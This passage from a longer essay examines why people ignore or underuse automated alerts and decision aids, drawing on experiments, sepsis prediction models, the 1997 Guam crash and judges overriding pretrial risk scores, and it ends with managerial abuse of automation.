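| 1 in 20 | 51% | 83% |

A hospital that tests the software in intensive care, where the condition is common, could easily misjudge how the software will perform on an ordinary ward.

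Doctors find it hard to work out what a positive test result means from probabilities. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes a 1998 experiment in which Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 48 doctors to interpret positive results for four different conditions. The doctors answered correctly in 10 per cent of cases when the information came as probabilities, and in 46 per cent when it came as counts of people.

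Most of the alerts from a working air traffic control system can be false or a nuisance. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 per cent of the alerts warning en-route controllers of a possible conflict between aircraft were a nuisance. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 such alerts from a West African system and judged 313 false.

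### How a more sensitive alarm can protect fewer people

Designers who fear misses set thresholds low, and they may be right to if operators answer every alert. Suppose again that walking to a patient's bed counts as 1 unit of harm and missing a case as 500. Suppose also that nurses always recognise the condition at the bedside but never find it without an alert. If they answer every alert, the low threshold leads to 5,094 units of harm from walks and 500 from the one missed case, or 5,594 in total. The high threshold leads to 1,089 units from walks and 5,000 from ten missed cases, or 6,089 in total, which is slightly more.

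The result changes if nurses answer a smaller share of alerts when more of them are false. Suppose nurses can't tell true alerts from false ones, and answer 60 per cent of them at the low threshold and 90 per cent at the high one.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts raised | 5,094 | 1,089 |
| True cases the software catches | 99 | 90 |
| True cases the nurses reach | 59 | 81 |
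| Total harm, in units | About 23,400 | About 10,500 |

The less sensitive software now protects more patients and causes less than half the harm. The low threshold produces almost five times as many alerts, and nurses would have to answer about 89 per cent of them for it to do as well.

A designer who tests only the software will never see this, because the software's own miss rate is lower at the low threshold. The designer's incentives also favour a low threshold. People can blame the developer when the software misses a case, but when a nurse ignores a true alert, the software is on record as having worked.

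In a Berlin experiment on alarm thresholds, sixty students ran a simulated chemical plant while an alarm system flagged faulty containers. The students had no other way to check the containers. The versions of the system were equally good at telling faulty containers from sound ones but had different thresholds. With a low threshold, 43 per cent of alarms were true, and most students answered some alarms and ignored others. With a higher threshold, 69 per cent were true, and the students answered nearly every alarm. The higher-threshold system missed more faults by itself, but students using it missed fewer than those using the low-threshold system.

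This supports a higher threshold, but it doesn't show that hospitals would get the same benefit. Three in ten of the containers were faulty, a far higher rate than in most safety work. The students also lost as much money for a needless repair as for a missed fault, so it was reasonable to ignore an alarm that was probably false. Nurses have a much stronger reason to answer a doubtful alert.

### The cry-wolf effect

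Researchers call the loss of response after repeated false alarms the "cry-wolf" effect. To study it, they distinguish between acting when an alarm sounds and leaving the task alone when it is silent. In 2001 Joachim Meyer called the first "compliance" and the second "reliance", using "reliance" more narrowly than usual. If the two are independent, false alarms should make people slower to act on alarms, and misses should make them watch the raw data more closely when the alarm is silent.

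Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006). Each student used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. The gauge went out of its safe range in half of the trials, and the student had to press a key when this happened. Some students had no aid, some had an alarm that was always right, and the rest had an alarm that was right in only 60 per cent of trials. This last alarm came in two versions, one whose errors were all false alarms and one whose errors were all misses, and the researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

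| Alarm | Average response time when a true alarm sounded | Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 seconds, for the same failures | 3.03 |
| Always right | 0.41 seconds | 3.20 |
| Misses only | 0.37 seconds | 2.61 |
| False alarms only | 1.69 seconds | 2.04 |

Students whose alarm missed some failures but never gave false alarms responded to it as fast as students with a perfect alarm, since they had no reason to doubt it when it sounded. They made up for the misses by watching the gauge, and failed to report only 5 per cent of the failures the alarm missed. False alarms harmed performance more than misses did, making students slower and less accurate than those with no alarm at all. Students who got false alarms still reported 93 per cent of the failures that the alarm correctly signalled, so the cry-wolf effect here was mostly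 delay, probably because they checked the gauge first.

False alarms also affected what students did while the alarm was silent. Students whose alarm gave false alarms could safely have ignored the gauge until it sounded, because it never missed a failure. But they tracked the target worse than students with the perfect alarm, even in trials with no failures or alarms, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. The effects of misses and false alarms therefore partly overlapped, since both changed what students did while the alarm was silent. False alarms also changed how students responded when it sounded. Dixon and colleagues suggested that people notice false alarms more easily than misses, and may conclude that the whole system is unreliable. With only about eight students in each group, the experiment is better evidence of the direction of these effects than of their size.

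A later experiment found an advantage for a system that gave more false alarms than misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots perform a tracking task while watching for aircraft on a collision course. One group's alert made as many misses as false alarms, and another's made four false alarms for every miss. The second group responded more slowly in some conditions, but it was much better at detecting conflicts and also tracked better. The researchers could not fully explain the large gain in detection. They also warned against extending the result to very rare events, where most alerts would be false, because about 70 per cent of the second group's alerts were true.

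People may also keep answering false alarms when checking takes little effort. In Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton's *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, 60 students played a mining game in which a sound signalled that they should check a cart in a hidden window. Some versions of the alarm gave several times as many false alarms as others, but students answered about 97 per cent of alarms overall, with no clear difference between versions. The alarm was right more often than not. Zuniga and colleagues thought the false alarms made so little difference because students could look with a click and lost little in the game by doing so.

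People at work may also be able to spot the danger without the alarm. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts from real operations, 47 per cent of which were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have slower responses to true alerts, more true alerts without a response, or more cases of aircraft getting too close. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded, so they were not depending on it to find the conflict. A nurse who can't see her patients from her desk is less able to notice a problem before the alarm sounds.

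Across experiments, though, people respond to how often alarms are right. Schuler combined 22 studies of people who used an imperfect aid while doing another task. For every 10-point rise in the percentage of alarms that were true, the share that people followed without checking rose by about 7 percentage points, and the share they checked first fell by about 5. The figures on checking come from only three studies. An operator who checks the patient before acting on a doubtful alert is using the system sensibly, so a fall in unchecked responses isn't necessarily disuse. It is disuse if she neither acts nor checks when the chance of harm justifies a check.

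### Is there a minimum useful accuracy?

In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated how accurate an aid must be before it helps. They took 35 comparisons of people's performance with and without an imperfect aid, scored each by whether the aid made a statistically significant difference, and fitted a line to the results. The line crossed from harm to benefit where the aid was right in 70 per cent of cases (95 per cent confidence interval: 63 to 77 per cent). Below that accuracy, people would often do better to ignore the aid, and using it would be misuse.

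Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They dropped studies that had no suitable comparison with unaided work, added newer ones, and measured each effect's size. Their estimate of the crossover was similar, at 65 per cent, but its interval ran from 39 to 72 per cent. Only two of their 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and the same research group had run both, using similar flight tasks. Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a crossover without those two studies.

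The 70 per cent figure is also a poor guide to alarms for rare events, because it includes every case in which the system correctly gives no alert. The software in the first example is right about 95 per cent of patients, although only 2 per cent of its alerts are true. Software that never gave an alert would help nobody, yet it would be right about 99.9 per cent of them. Rein and colleagues had this problem when assessing a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft. The tool exceeded their threshold when they counted all the cases in which it correctly gave no alert, and fell short when they counted none. They looked for a similar threshold in the share of alerts that were true, but found no reliable relationship between that share and performance.

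### Giving up on an algorithm that errs

People also reject systems that give a forecast or a diagnosis for every case, which false alarms can't explain. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants made forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and could earn money for accuracy. Some first saw how a statistical model performed, some saw how a human forecaster performed, and others saw both or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or the human's. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

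Losing some confidence after an error is reasonable when there is little other evidence. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a new system errs in one case in 10, and a 10 per cent chance that it errs in half of all cases. If it gets the first case wrong, the chance that it errs in half of all cases rises to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.09), or about 36 per cent. But participants who had watched the model outperform the human had better evidence than one error, and they still often chose the human, which is disuse by the expected-loss test.

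Later experiments have confirmed part of this finding. In *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2017), Prahl and Van Swol found no general preference for human advice over automated advice, but after bad advice, people reduced their use of automated advice more than their use of human advice. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The evidence that people react harshly to an algorithm's errors is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they dislike algorithms from the start.

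Feedback has also had mixed effects. Dzindolet's group found that disuse fell when people learned that software performed better than they did, but many of Dietvorst's participants saw the model do better and still rejected it. One possible reason is that a summary of results makes people focus on the overall comparison, while seeing forecasts one at a time makes them notice each mistake. A hospital that wants nurses to judge a system fairly could show them its successes and failures, along with the results nurses get without it.

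### Confidence, effort and reputation

An operator may accept that a system is good and still think she is better. Ibrahim and colleagues list overestimating one's own ability as a possible cause of under-reliance, along with past errors, systems that are hard to interpret, and discomfort with automation. The earlier coupon experiments, in which most students bet on themselves over better software, are consistent with this. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly also heeded algorithmic advice less than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result. Experience can help an operator recognise bad advice, but here it seems to have made people reject good advice too.

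Using a system also takes effort. If checking a patient takes five minutes, nurses using the low-threshold software in the first example spend about 4.3 hours checking patients for every true case it finds, compared with about one hour for the high-threshold version. They could spend that time on other patients, and someone with several urgent jobs will cut back on the one that seldom turns anything up. Similarly, when participants in Schuler's experiments had to look for threats and track a target at once, they accepted less accurate detection so that they could focus more on tracking. That can be a sensible trade in a laboratory game, but in a hospital it depends on whether the nurse knows how much each task matters.

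Professionals may also worry that using a machine's help makes them look less capable. In *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (2007), Arkes, Shaffer and Medow asked people to judge physicians in written scenarios. Participants rated a physician who used a computer aid as less capable than one who made the diagnosis unaided. The worry therefore has some basis, but the study doesn't show how often it leads doctors to avoid an aid, and attitudes may have changed since then. Where using a system is standard practice, a doctor may worry more about having to explain why she ignored it.

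### Radiologists who give AI too little weight

Disuse can be partial, as when an operator moves towards a system's advice but not far enough. Suppose a radiologist's own reading suggests a 20 per cent chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4. An AI system supplies independent evidence that should multiply the odds by 9, giving 9 to 4, or about 69 per cent. If she gives this evidence half the weight it deserves, she multiplies the odds by only 3, the square root of 9, and reaches 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent. If she treats patients only when pneumonia is more likely than not, she will wrongly decide against treatment, even though she took the advice into account.

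*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without an AI system's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The system was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their assessments on average, while the clinical history did. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading, compared with an ideal decision-maker who combined the same information correctly.

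They also found that radiologists mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own. If both predictions are based on the same shadow in the image, the AI's agreement adds less evidence than it seems to. Simply telling radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make this mistake worse. The researchers concluded that, unless people can learn to avoid such errors, assigning each case to either a radiologist or the AI will usually be better than having a radiologist use the AI's advice.

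This does not necessarily contradict the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions. People can give advice too little weight on average and still fail to recognise when it is wrong. The two tasks also differed, since the mammogram readers saw a suggested category and the chest X-ray readers saw probabilities.

### What reduces disuse

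The hospital can start by choosing an alert threshold that suits the place where it will use the software. If it wants one alert in five to be true, it can allow up to four false alerts for each true one. If one patient in 1,000 has the condition and the software catches 80 per cent of cases, 100,000 patients produce 80 true alerts, so the hospital can allow 320 false ones, a false-alarm rate of about 0.3 per cent. If the software can't reach that rate without missing many more cases, the hospital has to accept more false alerts, find staff to answer them, or use the software only on patients at higher risk.

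Graded alerts are meant to keep a low threshold without treating every alert as equally urgent. In the invented hospital, the software could show a red alert for the 1,089 patients above the high threshold and an amber one for the 4,005 above only the low threshold. About 8 per cent of the red alerts would be true, but only nine of the amber ones, or about one in 445. By the earlier figures, answering every amber alert would take 4,005 units in walks and save 4,500 by finding those nine patients. A nurse who ignored all the amber alerts would therefore do only slightly more harm overall than one who answered them, though the nine patients would bear most of it.

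The Berlin experiment also tested graded alerts. In a three-level system, 88 per cent of the highest-level alerts were true, 50 per cent of the middle and 18 per cent of the lowest. Students performed better with it than with the single low-threshold alarm, but not as well as with the single higher-threshold one. Most of them ignored the lowest level, which suggests that the grading helped mainly by letting them raise the threshold for themselves. A two-level system brought no clear improvement. An extra level gives a busy operator one more thing to interpret, and Wickens and Colcombe also found no general benefit from adding a middle one. In their first experiment it made the pilots' tracking worse.

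Operators may also adapt faster if they know how often alerts are true. In Schuler's experiments, people who were told this adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than people who had to learn it from experience. The benefit could be larger for a rare condition, because a nurse might need hundreds of alerts to learn the figure. But if she knows only that one alert in 50 is true, she may decide not to check the patient. She also needs to know that a check is worthwhile whenever the chance of a true alert is above one in 500.

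Letting people adjust a system's numerical output can reduce their aversion to using it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that participants were considerably more likely to use an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts, and that they made better forecasts as a result. This held even when they could make only small changes, and allowing larger ones made little difference to how many people chose the model. Participants seem to have cared more about having some control than about how much they had. A tight limit on changes also protects accuracy by preventing people from replacing a good forecast with a much worse one.

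This is harder to apply to an alarm, which either sounds or doesn't. A hospital could let nurses change the threshold for a particular patient within limits, but researchers have seldom tested alarms that operators can adjust. The limits would stop nurses from correcting a large error, such as a very low score for a patient who is plainly ill, so they would still need a way to overrule the system and call the doctor.

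## Disuse in practice: hospital alerts, aviation warnings and court risk scores

A hospital's effort to reduce disuse should depend on how much harm disuse does. A common view is that it does little, because an operator who ignores a machine only does what she would have done without it. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026) defends a version of this view. The paper studies community health workers in rural India and argues that a worker who rejects a chatbot's correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, so the chatbot has at worst added nothing. But a worker who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. The paper concludes that "being conservative is usually safe" in such settings, so designers should guard against overreliance first.

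This is reasonable for a routine question that the worker could easily answer another way. But it measures harm against what would have happened without the chatbot, so rejecting good advice never counts as harm, however many people the advice would have saved. The expected-loss test compares the choices the operator has now, so a death she could have prevented by following good advice counts as much as one she causes by following bad advice. The researchers note that expert guidance often reaches these workers late, and that a missed referral for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, can threaten lives. If the worker rejects the chatbot's correct advice to refer a patient, the result is a missed referral.

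Their data also suggest that disuse could be the more common error. They showed 61 workers a mixture of correct and incorrect answers. On questions with a clear answer, the workers said they would follow 84.7 per cent of the correct answers and 58.7 per cent of the incorrect ones. If these rates held for a chatbot that was right 95 per cent of the time, then in 1,000 answers workers would reject about 145 of the 950 correct ones and follow about 29 of the 50 incorrect ones. Following an incorrect answer would have to do about five times as much harm, on average, as rejecting a correct one for the total harm from each error to be equal. It may well do that much harm, and workers would probably treat a more accurate chatbot differently, but nobody should assume that overreliance does more harm overall without making this calculation.

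Making workers less likely to follow wrong advice need not make them more likely to reject correct advice. When the chatbot used the formal voice of the health department, workers followed 9.1 per cent of its wrong answers to these questions and rejected 9.5 per cent of its correct ones. When it told stories about fellow workers, they followed 90 per cent of the wrong answers and rejected 25 per cent of the correct ones. The groups were small, and the differences in how often workers rejected correct advice were not statistically significant.

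### What a sepsis alert is worth

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released a model for predicting sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7 per cent of which involved sepsis. The model's "area under the curve" was 0.63, which means it would give a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

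*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the model caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases and that 12 per cent of its alerts were correct, or about one in eight. With a sepsis rate of 7 per cent, these figures imply that the model flagged about 19 per cent of hospitalisations (0.07 × 0.33 / 0.12).

Clinicians had already noticed many of the true cases. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that, of all patients with sepsis, 7 per cent were identified by the model and had been missed by a clinician. Since 7 per cent of hospitalisations involved sepsis, these cases made up about 0.5 per cent of all hospitalisations, or roughly one in 40 of those flagged. If a missed case is 500 times as bad as a walk to the bedside, a one-in-40 chance of finding one still justifies the walk. But staff would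 have to check almost a fifth of their patients, so a nurse with other urgent work was not obviously wrong to give these alerts low priority.

Epic objected that the researchers had set a low alert threshold. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* also reports that a sample of 11,500 patients linked the system to 4 per cent lower mortality among those with sepsis. The threshold objection is weak, because the researchers' setting was within Epic's recommended range and a higher one would have caught less than a third of cases. One of the researchers gives a better explanation for the disagreement in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. He said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

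Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on about 227,000 hospital visits at four US health systems. The second version did better at all four. In the comparison below, both versions are set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

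| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who went on to have sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Nurses see a much higher share of false alerts than these figures suggest. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so it can flag the same patient many times. If each high score counts as an alert, and an alert is true only when sepsis follows within 12 hours, there were 21 to 35 alerts for each true one. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were false. A manager may therefore read that up to a quarter of flagged patients develop sepsis, while nurses find that perhaps one alert in 30 is correct.

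In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 still used the first. Whether a nurse is wrong to ignore an alert depends partly on which version her hospital runs.

The study's definition of sepsis also hides disuse. It counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture, such as a blood sample to test for infection, and given antibiotics. If staff ignored a correct alert and never treated the patient, the study would count the alert as a false alarm.

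### Whether a prompt response saves lives

Studies of other sepsis warnings report fewer deaths when staff respond quickly. Adams and colleagues studied Johns Hopkins University's Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) across more than 590,000 patient encounters. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. After adjustment for other differences, the relative reduction was 18.7 per cent.

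*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, rated this study at serious risk of bias because staff don't respond at random. They may respond faster when a patient is clearly infected or more nurses are on duty, and both could also affect the patient's survival.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a prompt response does nothing at all. On well-staffed shifts, 10 per cent of patients die and nurses respond promptly to 80 per cent of alerts. On short-staffed shifts, 16 per cent die and nurses respond promptly to 40 per cent. With 1,000 patients on each kind of shift, the deaths are:

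- Prompt response: 80 + 64 = 144 deaths among 1,200 patients, or 12 per cent.
- Late response: 20 + 96 = 116 deaths among 800 patients, or 14.5 per cent.

Mortality appears 17 per cent lower with a prompt response, although responding promptly saved nobody. Statistical adjustment removes this kind of error only for differences that the researchers measured well. The comparison can instead understate the benefit of a prompt response if staff hurry to the patients who look sickest, because those patients are more likely to die.

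Other designs avoid comparing attentive staff with inattentive staff.

| Comparison | Result | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt response against late response (TREWS) | 18.7% lower mortality | Staffing, or how obvious the infection was |
| After a deep-learning sepsis warning against before it | 17% lower mortality | Other changes at the hospital during the same period |
| Groups randomly assigned to a warning or to usual care (Thailand) | 68% against about 60% received antibiotics within an hour | Chance, or differences left by randomising groups |

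The before-and-after study compared actual deaths with a forecast of how many would have occurred without the warning. The forecast accounted for patient mix, patient numbers, season and existing trends, so *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* treats the study as less vulnerable to bias than the TREWS comparison. The Thai trial, described in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, is the best evidence that a warning changes what staff do. But it took place at a single hospital, and giving antibiotics faster does not necessarily reduce deaths.

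A randomised trial can also estimate the effect of responding to an alert, even though no hospital would order nurses to ignore alerts. Suppose a hospital randomly decides whether the software displays each patient's alerts or only records them. Among flagged patients with sepsis, 11 per cent die when the software hides the alerts and 10 per cent die when it displays them, and nurses respond to half of the alerts they see. If an alert helps only when somebody responds, responding lowers mortality by 1/0.5 = 2 percentage points among the patients whose nurses respond. This calculation doesn't depend on which nurses respond or why.

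The FDA has since cleared TREWS, according to HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026). The article also reports that the system has reduced deaths by nearly 20 per cent in dozens of hospitals, but that figure comes from Johns Hopkins.

It is still likely that ignoring a correct sepsis alert costs some lives, because early treatment matters so much. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that associates each hour's delay in treatment with a 4 per cent increase in mortality. This evidence is mostly useful for judging how big the loss might be. Suppose 10 per cent of patients with sepsis die, roughly the share at the four health systems that tested Epic's second version. Suppose also that ignoring a true alert delays treatment by three hours, that each hour raises mortality by 4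 per cent of its previous level, and that one alert in 25 is true. Each ignored alert then causes, on average,

1/25 × 0.10 × (1.04³ − 1) ≈ 0.0005 deaths,

or one death for every 2,000 ignored alerts. If answering an alert takes five minutes, the hospital would save a life for about 167 hours of nurses' time. Most hospitals would consider that worthwhile. But a nurse could ignore alerts for months without seeing any harm, and if a patient did die, nobody could be sure that a faster response would have saved her.

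### The warning that the FAA turned off at Guam

Organisations can also disuse a system on behalf of the people who work with it. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 hit high ground while approaching Guam's airport at night. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's account, *Boeing 747-300*.

The FAA had a system at Guam that could alert an air traffic controller when an aircraft flew too low. Because the system gave many nuisance alerts, the agency changed the software to block all alerts within 54 nautical miles of the radar. The system covered a radius of 55 nautical miles, so it could give alerts only in a ring one nautical mile wide, far from the runway. The FAA intended the change to be temporary, but it was still in place when flight 801 arrived, having taken effect in February 1995. The FAA mentioned the change in a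 July 1995 evaluation but required no action, and did not mention it in another evaluation in April 1997.

The NTSB concluded that the system, working as originally intended, would have given a warning about 64 seconds before impact. That would have been enough time for the controllers to alert the crew and for the crew to avoid the accident, according to the NTSB findings reproduced in the FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022). The NTSB gave the crew's errors as the probable cause and the FAA's decision to suppress the warnings as a contributing factor.

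The argument that disuse is the safe error implies that suppressing the warnings only returned Guam to the ordinary standard of care, in which the crew and the controllers watch the aircraft's altitude. That night the captain was tired and had lost track of his position. He did not react properly when the onboard warning system announced that the aircraft had reached the minimum altitude for the approach, or when the first officer called for him to abandon the landing. The radar controller had stopped monitoring the flight after passing it to the tower.

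People most need a warning when the usual safeguards have already failed, so how well they perform on average is a poor guide to what will happen if they ignore it. A crew may fly 9,999 of 10,000 approaches safely and still be in serious danger on most of the approaches where a low-altitude warning is correct.

The FAA could have dealt with the nuisance alerts, which were a real problem, without turning off almost the whole system. Within 17 days of the crash, it had adjusted the software's settings and restored full coverage, after which controllers received about 18 nuisance alerts a day. At that rate, they would have received about 16,000 during the roughly 900 days when the FAA suppressed the warnings. Dismissing them at 30 seconds each would have taken about 135 hours. Even if the chance of a preventable crash with 200 deaths in that period had been only one in 100, the expected loss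 from suppressing the warnings would have been two lives. The decision was therefore disuse by the expected-loss test, even without hindsight.

### Judges who override risk scores

Many US courts give judges a risk score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or commit an offence if released before trial. The score comes with a recommendation, which the judge can override. A judge may jail a defendant out of caution despite a recommendation to release him, but this harms the defendant immediately by taking away his liberty.

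Laboratory studies suggest that people often override good recommendations. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen. Participants predicted more accurately with an algorithm's help than without it, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone.

Disuse is harder to assess among real judges. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes what its researchers believed was the first randomised trial of risk scores with judges deciding real cases. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a widely known pretrial score. Providing the score had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what defendants did afterwards, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). *Man and machine* reports that judges who received the assessment's recommendations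 followed them 70 per cent of the time. These results are compatible because judges might have made many of the same decisions without the score. The other 30 per cent of decisions are disuse only if the judges had no good reason to depart from the recommendation.

Whether an override is justified depends on whether the judge can identify the defendants for whom the recommendation is wrong. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants, of whom 10 would miss court or commit an offence. A judge overrides the recommendation for 20 of them and jails each for 30 days. If she chooses no better than chance, she will on average stop 2 of the 10 and jail 18 people needlessly, which is 270 days of needless jail for each failure she prevents. If she knows enough to include 6 of the 10 among her 20, she will jail 14 people needlessly, or 70 days for each failure prevented. Even skilled overrides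 can jail many people needlessly when most of the group would have behaved well.

Judges differ in this skill. *Man and machine* describes a 2025 study of 62 judges in which a subset outperformed the algorithm. To find out why, the researchers trained a model on additional details from the case files, such as homelessness, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation. This model was better at predicting the decisions of the judges who outperformed the algorithm, but worse at predicting those of the judges who underperformed. The underperforming judges were also significantly more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although such an address did little to predict misconduct. The sample was small, but the results suggest that the better judges used the extra information well while the others were misled by part of it.

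Some overrides also treat people unequally. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judicial resistance to a risk score, reports that judges in Kentucky ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. The state had introduced its pretrial tool as a bail reform, but racial disparities in release grew and the total number of releases did not increase. In Virginia, judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. An audit of the algorithm alone could have missed both problems, because they arose in how judges departed from it.

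Judges have good reasons to override some recommendations. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) presents the argument for letting them do so when the data contain errors or the case is unusual. If a clerk has entered another man's convictions in a defendant's record, the score will be wrong, and a judge who notices should ignore it. In Virginia, strict use of the state's sentencing score would have lengthened young people's sentences, but judges were often lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. They may still have understood the risk. A judge may accept that a 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend than a 40-year-old and still think the younger defendant deserves a shorter sentence for the same crime, because courts have goals besides accurate prediction.

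But judges who override a score aren't always paying careful attention to the individual. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* also reports that simple decision trees with only a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. A judge who overrides a score may therefore be replacing one simple rule with another that nobody has tested, such as "jail people from out of state". Judges should keep the right to override, but courts should check how they use it, including whether they treat similar defendants of different races alike.

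### Why these losses rarely count as AI incidents

Disuse does the most harm when people have missed the danger themselves, or when rejecting the system's advice means doing something harmful, such as jailing someone. Investigators can easily overlook both kinds of harm. If a nurse ignores a correct sepsis alert and the patient dies, the software has worked, and the death certificate lists the infection. The hospital may record a delay in treatment, but neither record suggests an AI incident. Databases built on press reports, like the one Hoffmann used, will seldom include such a death, because there is no strange machine error for journalists to report.

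Unnecessary detention is even harder to see, because a jailed defendant has no chance to show how he would have behaved if released. Researchers can estimate how many jailed defendants would have behaved well, but they usually can't tell which ones. The court can see its mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, so judges get much clearer feedback about releasing too many people than about jailing too many.

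The loss at Guam came to light because aviation authorities investigate every fatal crash, whatever its apparent cause, and because the NTSB could work out when the missing warning would have sounded. Hospitals could similarly review each sepsis death for an alert that nobody answered. Some of these patients would have died anyway, so the reviews couldn't show how many lives a faster response would have saved. But they would show how often staff did not act on a correct warning, which a count of software failures leaves out.

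## Abuse: deploying a system without regard for the people who must work with it

A hospital that reviews its unanswered sepsis alerts may find that the nurses on duty never had time to answer them. If so, whoever arranged the nurses' work made the mistake. This fits Parasuraman and Riley's definition of abuse, which is automating a task for technical or economic reasons without due regard for the person who must do the remaining work.

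Some decisions make an operator's job harder without being abuse, so "due regard" needs a test. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies to AI a formula that American courts use to judge negligence, named after the judge Learned Hand. Someone who fails to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is its size. If the precaution only reduces the risk, P has to be the amount by which it lowers the probability.

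The managers of the invented hospital fail this test. At the low alert threshold, the software raised 5,094 alerts, and nurses answered 60 per cent of them. Answering the rest would take about 2,040 more walks to the bedside, at 1 unit of harm each, for a burden of about 2,040 units. It would find about 40 more patients, at 500 units each, for a benefit of about 20,000 units. Managers who neither find more staff nor raise the threshold are committing abuse. Never having asked how many alerts a nurse can answer is no excuse, because asking takes almost no effort.

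### How abuse changes the operator's job

Automation often moves human error from the operator to the designer. *Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse of Automation*, the unsigned summary of the 1997 paper, mentions an aircraft sensor that detects whether the wheels are bearing weight. Such a sensor can stop a pilot from using certain controls in the air. If it fails on the runway, it blocks those controls when the pilot is right to use them, and the pilot can't correct the problem in the seconds available. The designer made the mistake years earlier by assuming that the sensor would work. Such a mistake can affect every aircraft with the same part, rather than the single flight affected by a pilot's slip.

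Managers can make decisions for operators in advance by building a rule into the machine or its procedures. In one case from the same summary, a policy of refusing drivers manual control in bad weather contributed to a collision between transit trains. Managers may have good reasons for such a rule. If drivers make a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 trips and the automation once in 5,000, a ban on manual driving prevents most of the mistakes. But if the automation does worse than drivers on icy track, the ban causes harm on the days when a driver can see that something is wrong. The managers' mistake is to apply the average to every day and leave the driver no way to object.

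Many organisations instead keep a person "in the loop" to approve the system's decisions. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) gives three reasons for doing so. The person may do part of the work, catch the system's errors, or absorb legal liability that would otherwise fall on the developer. A reviewer can catch errors only if she has time, information and the authority to disagree. Without them, her review is nominal, although the organisation can still report that a person approved every decision.

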